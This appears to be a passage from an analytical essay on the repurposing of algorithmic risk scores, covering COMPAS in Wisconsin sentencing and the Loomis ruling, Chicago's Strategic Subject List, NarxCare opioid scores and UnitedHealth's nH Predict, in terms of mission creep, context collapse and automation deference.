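The housing association bought the arrears tool to offer help to tenants, which is what its makers designed it for. If its board discussed the purchase at length and voted for it, there is no mission creep, because the purpose has not changed and the board made a fresh decision. But if the staff assume that two flags in three are right because they read it in the brochure, the context has collapsed. Context can collapse even when a tool stays in one place, as it did for EuroSCORE, the heart surgery tool, when death rates fell.

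Mission creep can happen without context collapse. A careful lawyer on the city's legal team might know the conditions on Teresa's score of 71, check that nobody has offered help, and then use the score to decide which tenants should get an eviction notice as soon as the law allows. She would understand the score correctly, but nobody would have considered whether the department should use it this way.

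A statistics course would help the association's staff but not the lawyer, who probably knows the material already. She needs someone with the authority to decide what the score is used for. That person might readily approve the association's use without noticing that most of its flags are wrong.

### Does revalidation solve the problem?

A statistician might reply that the usual remedy is to retest the tool in its new setting and adjust it. If the association had followed its own tenants for six months before trusting the flags, it would have learned how few of the flags were right.

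This is largely correct for the base rate. The association could recalculate the percentages or raise the cut-off. Suppose a higher cut-off catches only half the tenants who are about to fall behind but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest. The tool would then flag about 15 people, 5 of them rightly. One in three flags would be right instead of one in thirteen, but the tool would miss five people who needed help instead of two. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome an unnecessary phone call is, but the association would at least know what it was choosing.

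The test is slow because true cases are rare. Among 1,000 tenants the association has only ten, and if the tool catches eight of them, its real success rate could be anywhere from about half to well over 90%. To observe a hundred cases, the association would have to follow 10,000 tenants. Helping people also interferes with the test, because a tenant who pays on time after a phone call looks like a false positive. Organisations may be tempted to skip the test. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS in sentencing without a completed validation study of the state's own population.

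A mismatch between the trait and the question is harder to repair. Suppose the clinic revalidates the insurer's forecasts by recording them, waiting a year and comparing them with what its patients cost. The forecasts are very accurate, so the clinic keeps sending nurses to the wrong people. The test and the tool both used cost as a stand-in, so the test could not show that cost was the wrong one. A tool that predicts arrests would pass a test against arrest records in the same way.

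Selbst and colleagues make a more general version of this point. Computer scientists use domain adaptation and transfer learning to fit a model to a new setting. According to the paper, these methods treat a change of context merely as a shift in how inputs and outcomes are distributed, which is too crude to capture how much social settings differ. The methods can in principle handle a lower base rate, which is a shift of that sort. But no amount of data on patients' costs can show that the clinic cares about something else. Selbst and colleagues argue this conceptually and don't test it against particular methods, but it seems right for mismatched traits.

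The statistician could rightly answer that this was a poor revalidation, since anyone who took the testing profession's rules seriously would have asked whether cost is a good measure of need. The audit of the health-risk algorithm found its fault by asking that question. But asking it doesn't repair the score. If cost is a poor measure of need, the clinic has to find a better one, collect new records and train a model on them, which would make it a different tool.

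Revalidation also does little to keep caveats from being lost. Even if the association commissions a good study of what its flags mean, somebody will still paste "high-risk tenant" into an email without the caveats.

Danks and London mention a simpler remedy, restricting a system to settings where it can do what the task demands. The insurer's finance department could then keep its forecast, but the clinic would have to stop using it.

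## COMPAS, a corrections tool used in sentencing

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections tried to limit how judges used COMPAS, commercial software that scores offenders' risk of committing further crimes. It included the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing, but told judges in the same reports that the scores weren't meant for deciding who goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. In 2013 a judge cited them anyway when he refused probation to Eric Loomis. Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes what happened in unusual detail.

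### What the scores were for

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) for the corrections industry. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that the scores come from 137 questions, some answered by offenders and the rest from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and whether the offender agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal".

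Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. It produces a risk assessment and a needs assessment. The risk assessment shows three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The needs assessment covers things like work, housing and drug use.

In that work, a high score is often a reason to give someone more help. Edward Latessa, who wrote a similar tool used in Ohio, told ProPublica that it shows a judge which offenders will probably fail on probation unless they get a lot of services. Wisconsin still uses COMPAS in this way. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), prisoners with a serious mental illness need a medium or high risk score to get into a programme that helps them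 find treatment and housing after release.

The department introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012. That year Jared Hoy, a department official, described the system in a presentation as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which officers could use the scores at every "decision point". These points included sentencing, because the department attached the scores to the presentence reports of people convicted of felonies.

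### How the scores reached the sentence

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the remaining charges on terms that let the judge consider them. Loomis's scores were high on all three bars.

The department explained in the presentence report that staff should use the scores to identify offenders who might benefit from help, and to choose which problems to work on during supervision. The warning about prison and severity came directly after this. But the prosecutor told the judge that the high scores were all "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness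 of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The sentence was six years in prison and five years of supervision. (ProPublica gives it as eight and a half years in prison, which doesn't match the court's figures.)

The document that contained the scores also stated a limit on the scope of their use, but it was nobody's job to enforce that limit.

It is less clear whether this was mission creep, because the new use was public. Probation and parole departments used such tools first, and sentencing courts took them up during a national effort to reduce reoffending. Several states passed laws requiring judges to see risk assessments. A Wisconsin appeals court approved the use of COMPAS in sentencing in 2015, though nobody had asked it to consider due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Each of these steps was a decision, but Wisconsin's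 highest court didn't consider the move from planning treatment to choosing a punishment until July 2016, about four years after the tool came into use across the state.

Brennan testified in another Wisconsin case that he had "wanted to stay away from the courts". He "gradually softened" on whether judges could use his software as he realised how many decisions they make.

### Why the score is a poor fit for fixing a sentence

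The Wisconsin Supreme Court called risk tools "a poor fit" for determining the length and severity of a sentence. COMPAS is meant to identify treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. A sentence also has other purposes, which the court listed as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping the offender away from the public. The risk that someone will reoffend has no bearing on how much punishment he deserves for his crime.

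Suppose two men steal identical lawnmowers. One is 20 and unemployed, and was first arrested at 14. The other is 50 and has a steady job. The younger man will probably get the higher risk score, and a probation officer might sensibly see him more often. But his crime is no worse, and many people would consider his youth a reason for leniency. A judge who adds prison time because of his score is punishing him partly for being young and out of work.

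Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk could be rated high risk. He thought the risk factors were more useful for setting probation conditions than for deciding who should go to prison.

This is context collapse, since one office can treat a score as a reason to give a man more support and another can treat it as a reason to lock him up. Horne's reference to "an individual who is at high risk" also left out a caveat in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which explains that COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups, not of individuals. Any forecast about a person rests on what happened to other people, but the caveat matters because a high-risk group also contains people who won't reoffend, and the judge can't tell from the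 score whether Loomis is one of them. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent.

The judge also didn't know which group Loomis resembled. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that a sentencing court can't tell whether COMPAS is comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. In a January notice to staff, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections called norming the tool on a comparable local population an important step. The department had by then been using COMPAS for more than four years. A draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, compared about 21,000 Wisconsin assessments with the general comparison group that the department had used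 until then.

Norming shows whether a score is high by Wisconsin's standards. A validation study is needed to show whether people there with high scores go on to reoffend, and the court found that nobody had completed one for the state. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. New York's study found the accuracy of the reoffending scale satisfactory, but a 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A second study, in 2010, found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not.

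### What the court allowed

The court nevertheless upheld the sentence unanimously. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating due process, as long as the judge observes certain limits.

A judge may use the score as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. The score may not be used to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

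These rules are hard to apply to a case like Loomis's. When the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who finds that a man can't be supervised safely has more or less decided to imprison him. Yet the score may inform that finding but must not determine whether he goes to prison. The court presumably meant that the score can be a factor but not the deciding one. Whether a judge has followed the rules then depends on how much weight the judge gave the score, which nobody else can observe.

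Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it for the sentence. But a judge who changes a sentence at all because of the score has relied on it to some extent, and there is little reason to look at a score that never changes anything.

The court also required a written advisement in every presentence report that includes COMPAS scores. Besides the limits, it must tell the judge that:

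- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the court can't see how COMPAS weighs different factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and users need to keep monitoring and re-norming such tools as populations change.
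- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The best-known of the studies on race is ProPublica's. Angwin and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Among those who did, it had rated 47.7% of the white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of the Black ones. Northpointe rejected the analysis and said the results did not accurately reflect how its model performs. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for both groups, so a check of its overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference. (Broward County used the scores for decisions about release before trial. An official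 there told ProPublica that the county didn't think the risk factors had any bearing on a sentence.)

### What two judges said about the score's effect

When Horne later ruled on Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing, he said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had not mentioned COMPAS. He had used the scores to corroborate what he already thought. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given them little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he wouldn't be challenging the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS.

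This is a serious reply to anyone who cites the case as an example of a computer sending a man to prison. If Horne was right, he was not deferring to the software. But he was assessing his own reasoning after the fact, with his decision under challenge, and he could have been sincerely mistaken. He also compared his sentence only with the one he would have given without a score. He might have reconsidered probation if all three bars had been low, which would mean the scores did matter.

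In February 2013, Paul Zilly was in court in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed. Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which showed a high risk of violent crime and a medium risk of reoffending in general. He said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

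A public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he hadn't designed COMPAS for sentencing and didn't like the idea of basing a decision on it alone. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he probably would have given that sentence without COMPAS.

By Babler's own account, COMPAS was responsible for about six months of the difference between one year in jail and two in prison, and he would probably have exceeded the plea deal without it. Six months in prison is still a lot to base on a score for violence, given the state of the evidence. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime did so within two years. The figure may have been different in Wisconsin, where nobody had checked.

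Two judges' recollections can't show how often scores change sentences. Experiments that give judges the same case with and without a score are better suited to that question.

### Can a written warning work?

*State v. Loomis*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, argues that the advisement is unlikely to make judges appropriately sceptical. One reason is that it doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders' scores doesn't learn which studies these were or how large a disparity they found. If a Black defendant scores eight, the judge can't tell whether to treat the score as a seven or a four, or to ignore it.

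Judges also can't readily evaluate COMPAS themselves, because its method is secret and most of them would struggle to assess it even if it weren't. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that her own court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem", and that at the hearing the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused.

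The comment also describes pressures on judges to rely on the tools despite the warnings. Some states require judges to use risk assessments, and a model sentencing code endorses them, which suggests to judges that the tools are reliable. Another pressure is anchoring, the tendency for a number to influence a later judgement even when it is weak evidence, so a judge who knows all the warnings can still drift towards a longer sentence after seeing three high scores.

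The comment didn't test these predictions on judges reading the advisement. But Loomis's case was a small test of the idea, since his presentence report already contained the most important warning. The Supreme Court would say the warning worked, because Horne knew about it and gave the scores little weight. A sceptic would say it failed, because the prosecutor urged the forbidden use and Horne named the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation. The same transcript supports both views, which suggests that it will be hard to prove when a warning has failed.

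An advisement can be useful even if it doesn't change a judge's mind. Defence lawyers can quote it in court, and because judges must give independent reasons, an appeal court at least has an explanation to read. Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. The *State v. Loomis* comment favours excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until there are more studies.

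The court noted that the caution about Wisconsin's missing validation study could be removed or revised once a study was done. If more studies lead to several accuracy warnings being dropped from the form, a judge might reasonably conclude that the tool has been cleared for general use, even though the limits on its purpose are as necessary as before.

### COMPAS since the ruling

COMPAS's maker, equivant, announced the ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The text of the announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, quotes the condition that judges must observe the court's limitations, but people who read only the headline won't know there are any.

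The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017. In *Predicting Future Criminals*, Lu (2025) treats the Wisconsin decision as the foundation for thinking about constitutional limits on such tools, but notes that it is a state-level ruling and that there is little other precedent.

COMPAS remains in wide use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025 and spent about $1.16 million on the software that includes it. The department says COMPAS informs decisions from arrest to discharge, including which programmes prisoners enter, how closely officers supervise people and how they respond to violations. The department's head is now Jared Hoy, who gave the pinball presentation in 2012.

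*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* takes a narrower approach, checking the scores against misconduct inside the New Mexico jail. The jail had the tool validated in 2020, but its population and the rules on pretrial detention had since changed. This kind of local revalidation is close to what the testing profession's standards call for.

There is much less evidence on whether Wisconsin's judges obey the limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, an undergraduate thesis that used the department's data, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. That is mildly reassuring, but judges could still be using the score in some cases, and differences in the seriousness of the crimes could hide the effect.

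A defendant who suspects that a judge misused the score would find this very hard to prove. In *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied a 2022 state supreme court test for claims that a judge relied on an improper factor. The transcript must clearly show that the factor was "the sole cause of a harsher sentence", and the claim fails if the judge's remark had a reasonable connection to a proper factor. The case concerned the right to silence, not COMPAS, and the decision doesn't set a precedent.

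If courts apply this test to COMPAS, almost any mention of a score will pass, because the risk of reoffending is a proper factor in sentencing. The Loomis rule would even make a breach harder to prove, because judges must list the other reasons that support the sentence, and once they have, it is very difficult to show that the score was the sole cause of any part of it. Babler's admission was the sort of evidence a defendant would need, but he made it nine months after the sentencing, when Zilly was already in prison.

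## Police, health and identity checks put to new uses

Eric Loomis's appeal led a court to state the purpose of COMPAS, a corrections tool used in sentencing. Three other American systems are documented well enough to compare an intended use with a later one. The Chicago police department wrote some new uses of a risk list into its own orders and left room for others. NarxCare's score for patients who take controlled drugs is meant to prompt clinicians to look further, but one clinician treated it as a reason to refuse treatment. nH Predict forecasts how long patients will stay in nursing care. The insurer denies that the alleged new use happened, and a court has yet to decide.

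### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department began using statistical models in 2012 to predict who would be involved in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for them. In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which had 426 people on it.

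Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice*. They say it aimed to direct limited resources to people at risk of being involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators.

The first model predicted only who would become a murder victim. It had two inputs, both from arrest records. One was how many of the people arrested with the person later became murder victims. The other was the number of indirect links, where someone arrested with the person had also been arrested, on a different occasion, with a later victim. The model gave more weight to recent links and did not factor in whether the person had ever hurt anyone.

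Only three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were murdered in the following year. That is more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, but 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list.

Commanders received the names without specific instructions on what to do about them. The department's leaders suggested using its existing gang violence programmes where possible. In one of the 22 districts, the commander or her deputy visited people on the list with someone from a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders. Elsewhere, officers mostly just made contact with people at home or when they happened to see them. Saunders and colleagues also observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the presentations. The advice senior officers did give included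 looking for ways to detain people on the list for longer, instead of arresting them for minor offences and releasing them within hours.

The researchers then compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or a murder. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one "contact card", a police record of an encounter, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

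That last figure is based on nine arrests among the people on the list and five in the matched group, so its exact size is unreliable. The extra contact with police didn't explain the difference. Saunders and colleagues offer the department's own explanation, that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

The researchers acknowledge that the list may have served justice if it helped police find people who had shot someone. The victims and perpetrators of gun violence are often the same people. But the model predicted who would be killed, and the evaluation didn't test whether it could identify killers. A man could come under suspicion because two people he was once arrested with had since died violently.

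### From 426 names to almost 400,000 scores

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that later versions of the list's model predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within the next 18 months. The fifth version used eight inputs, including age at the latest arrest, drug arrests and gang affiliation. The researchers calculated the scores from data without names, and the police department then matched the scores to individuals.

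Anyone police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for something unrelated to violence, such as speeding. Someone with a gunshot wound but no arrest record would not receive one. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

The uses had multiplied as well:

- The Custom Notification Program used the scores to help choose people to connect with social services.
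- A programme for the "enhanced prosecution" of repeat offenders let district commanders treat the score as one of ten possible criteria for including someone.
- The department described the list as one of four technical components of its strategy against gang violence.
- From March 2015, officers began to mention scores in arrest reports, sometimes only to note that the person didn't have one.

The offer of services carried a legal risk. Under a police order, people who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again, even if no court had ever convicted them. A rule that restricted the scores to offers of help would not have protected these people, because the risk came from the offer itself. The equivalent for Teresa, the hypothetical tenant, would be agreeing to see a debt adviser and having the city count the appointment against her the next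 time she paid late.

Outside agencies also had access to the scores. The county sheriff signed a data-sharing agreement in July 2015 and used the scores partly for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to resolve conflicts and manage anger. Police briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender in a shooting had a score. Prosecutors sometimes received records containing defendants' scores. Senior technical staff nevertheless told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, which suggests they didn't know how widely the scores had been shared.

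### Was it mission creep?

Some of these changes were made openly. The sheriff's agreement was a signed document, and the police orders covering repeat offenders and gang violence were available online. Koops's definition of creep would not cover these changes if the department had also debated them, but the Inspector General does not describe any such debate.

Even inside the department, the orders seem not to have made the change visible. Several staff, including a bureau chief and district commanders, told the inspectors that the models were intended only for the Custom Notification Program, although the department's own orders, which were available to read, said otherwise. This is close to what Koops means by an imperceptible transformation.

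The search for suspects is a clearer case of creep, because it seems to have started with officers who had a list of names and a shooting to solve. They weren't breaking any rule. Individual orders mentioned particular uses of the scores, but the department had no overall policy on what they were for. It let all officers look up the scores, whatever their duties, and didn't monitor who did. Outside agencies said they had received no guidelines either.

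The list's original purpose left room for police enforcement as well as social services. The pilot's stated aim covered perpetrators from the beginning, and the gang programmes that leaders recommended included tougher legal sanctions. The purpose was so vague that nobody had a firm basis for objecting when enforcement grew.

The Chicago Police Department responded to the RAND findings in August 2016 with a statement, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review*, that called them a review of the project's "first phase". By then the department was using the fifth version of the model, and neither it nor RAND had evaluated versions two through five. The RAND results therefore can't show how well the later scores worked, but the department had no better evidence.

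The Chicago Police Department shut the models down on 1 November 2019, shortly after the federal money ran out. The Chicago Office of Inspector General still had to recommend that the department delete the scores from its databases, remove references to them from its orders and ensure that other agencies no longer received them, even by email. The Custom Notification Program continued without the models, and the people it contacted could still face harsher charges.

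### NarxCare

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs so that doctors and pharmacists can see what a patient has already received. NarxCare, commercial software from Appriss Health (now Bamboo Health), turns these records into scores. The company's *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) presents it as an aid to clinical decisions, meant to help care teams address substance use disorder and improve patients' outcomes.

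The software produces separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and another for the risk of a fatal overdose. According to a paper quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management*, the scores are displayed prominently in the software clinicians ordinarily use. The prescriptions behind the scores take more effort to read.

NarxCare's maker, Bamboo Health, says in its *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) that a clinician can use the overdose score as an indicator to guide a further look at the patient's prescriptions. The score should not replace the clinician's own judgement or be the "sole justification" for giving or withholding a drug, and the company doesn't intend it for urgent decisions. The company's *NarxCare ORS Overview* (2023), which Alaska's state government hosts on its website, repeats the main point.

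The fact sheet also explains that clinicians need to look beyond the score because the prescription data leave out depression and other mental illnesses, addiction, breathing problems, liver and kidney disease, and any previous overdose. All of these may affect the risk of an accidental fatal overdose. A clinician who relies on the score alone could therefore underestimate the risk for someone with severe lung disease and few prescriptions, or overestimate it for someone who has many prescriptions because she has been in pain for years and has taken her medicine as directed.

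KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports a later use of Narx Scores, which can limit the prescribing of painkillers much as a credit score affects the terms of a loan. In the version republished by Medical Xpress (2023), one patient recalled that while she was waiting for an MRI scan before a hip replacement, a man told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

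If she remembered correctly, the score had gone from a reason to read her records to a reason not to treat her pain with those drugs. The population and data were the same, and a clinician was still deciding on a prescription, so only the severity of the consequence had changed. One person at a bedside could make this change in a sentence, without needing approval from the company or state government.

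We can't tell from one patient's memory how often such refusals happen. The possible reach is large, since Bamboo Health says its prescription-monitoring products are used in more than 40 states and territories, but that figure includes products other than NarxCare and doesn't measure how often patients are refused.

Whether this was mission creep is also debatable. The company intends the scores to inform prescribing, which includes decisions not to prescribe. A doctor who notices a high score, reads the history, finds two other doctors supplying the same opioid and declines to add a third prescription is using NarxCare as intended. The man at the scan may have done all of that and mentioned only the score. He departed from the intended use only if he relied on the score alone. In that case, the failure was probably deference as much as creep, because he did not exercise the judgement that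 the score was supposed to assist.

The word "sole" makes this limit hard to enforce because, as with the Wisconsin court's rule on COMPAS, a decision-maker can nearly always name a second factor. The limit appears in fact sheets and disclaimers, which the patient is unlikely to have seen and which don't oblige the hospital to check anything. Bamboo Health replies to critics that NarxCare doesn't make prescribing decisions, and that patients who believe a provider has wrongly denied them a controlled drug can contact the administrator of the state's prescription database or the state medical board. Such complaints are a slow remedy for a patient who is about to have an operation.

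Pain News Network's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports on a petition asking the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, to send the company behind NarxCare a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall. One supporter of the petition argued that doctors can't sensibly override a score unless they know what went into it.

The company that makes NarxCare has publicised a peer-reviewed study that it says validates the product as a way of screening patients for opioid risk. A good result in that study would support using the scores to choose whose records to read more closely, but would not justify refusing a patient on the score alone.

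Law enforcement officials have also started using tools of this kind, according to KFF Health News. This change of user is potentially bigger than the change at the bedside, because a police officer can't examine the patient or offer her a different treatment. Where a state law opened the prescription database to police, the change was at least public.

### nH Predict

Older Americans can receive their publicly funded Medicare benefits through private insurance plans, known as Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some members of these plans move to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Their plan pays for this care only as long as they meet Medicare's criteria. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, reviews these stays for UnitedHealth's plans, and its staff use a tool called nH Predict.

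UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool". The tool uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much function a patient will regain, how long the stay will last and what help the patient will need afterwards. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, can then order safety equipment or arrange care at home in good time.

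But in *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals to deny elderly patients care their plans owed them. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an account by a critic of the insurers, says Lokken's plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

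UnitedHealth responds that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict to deny care. It says coordinators can approve a stay but can't refuse one. If they are unsure, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool.

The same document acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they will review whether a stay is still medically necessary, a use that lies between planning and payment. Suppose the tool forecasts a 20-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17. She collects the facility's notes, isn't sure the patient still qualifies, and refers the case to a physician, who ends the coverage. The physician may never have seen the forecast, but without it the question might not have come up until day 25. The tool could therefore affect when payment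 stops even if the insurer's description is entirely accurate. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, and that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

How much room they had for that judgement is in dispute. The original complaint, as summarised in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a single patient with a projected stay of 20 days, that would allow a margin of about five hours. A target for the average across many patients would leave more room in individual cases. Either way, staff who have to answer for every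 departure from a forecast have a reason to make stays match it.

### What the numbers can show

Much of the publicity about the case concerns an alleged "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that this figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. By the same account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, about 20 would be appealed and about 18 of those reversed. The error rate among the other 9,980 is unknown, and one can't assume it is also 90%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

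A count of wrongful denials would also not establish how they came about. The newsletter cites a federal finding that plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials of nursing stays that naviHealth had processed. That is a serious criticism of the decisions, but a physician who applied the criteria too strictly without looking at nH Predict could have produced the same result as one who copied its forecast.

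A 2024 Senate investigation, cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. According to UnitedHealth, naviHealth began reviewing stays for its plans in July 2019, the same month the plans started using the tool. The timing suggests a link, but because the new reviewers, procedures and software were introduced together, the increase can't show which of them was responsible.

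### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. They depend on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

This limit has more force than the disclaimer on a NarxCare fact sheet, since patients can sue over a broken contract. But it specifies only who must decide, not what the tool is for. If a physician had signed every denial after a glance at the forecast, UnitedHealth could argue that the physician had made the decision. The patients could disagree, and the promise doesn't clearly settle whether a signature is enough.

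In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but not the source code. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. UnitedHealth then asked to change its formal answer to the lawsuit (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court granted the request on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has decided whether the central allegation is true.

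The documents about the developers' aims could also help settle whether this is a case of mission creep, because the clearest statement of the tool's purpose so far comes from a company defending itself in court. If the documents confirm that the developers built nH Predict for planning care, and the patients prove the rest of their case, then the system took on a much harsher use than its original one. If they show that the developers meant it to cut stays short from the beginning, there was no creep. That would hardly be better for the patients, who would then need to challenge the purpose itself.

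### The changes compared

The table sets out what changed in each case. The entries for nH Predict marked "alleged" are those that UnitedHealth denies.

| | Strategic Subject List | NarxCare | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | From preventing violence to finding suspects | Still prescribing | From planning care to ending payment (alleged) |
| Population | From 426 people listed to 399,412 scored | No change shown | No change shown |
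| Data | From shared arrests to eight inputs | No change shown | No change shown |
| User | From commanders to all officers and outside agencies | From clinicians to some law enforcement officials | No change shown |
| Severity | From a visit to possible harsher charges | From a closer look to refusal | From arranging help to loss of coverage (alleged) |
| Openly authorised | In part, by police orders and an agreement | Not the refusal | The use in setting review dates is acknowledged |
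| Context collapse | Yes | Not in the refusal | Only if the allegation is true |

Context collapse is clearest in Chicago. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. The Inspector General found that the department had identified 16.3% of them as confirmed members. The mistake might have been reasonable if the scores had covered only a short list of people chosen for their links to murder victims, but the database included everybody arrested in the last four years. An officer who believed it would have treated a speeding driver with a score as a gang member.

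Chicago's police department also didn't update its scores between August 2016 and January 2019, although the August 2016 scores covered only the following 18 months. For most of 2018, an officer who looked someone up saw a prediction for a period that had already ended.

The NarxCare refusal is different because the reader and setting were the kinds the score was made for. The reader may have given the score too much weight, but its meaning hadn't changed. A police officer who took a high score as evidence of drug dealing would be a better example of context collapse.

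An nH Predict estimate that similar patients went home after 19 days can help staff plan a patient's discharge, such as when to order a handrail. Medicare coverage depends on whether this particular patient still needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. Anyone who ended payment on day 19 because of the estimate would be treating what usually happened to other patients as a finding about what this one needs. UnitedHealth says its physicians don't do this.

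## Automation deference: what it is and when it is a mistake

A physician who glances at nH Predict's forecast and signs a denial of coverage has deferred to the software, even if the signature technically satisfies UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would make the decision.

In every case of automation deference, someone was responsible for making a finding (a conclusion drawn from the evidence about a particular person) and didn't make one.

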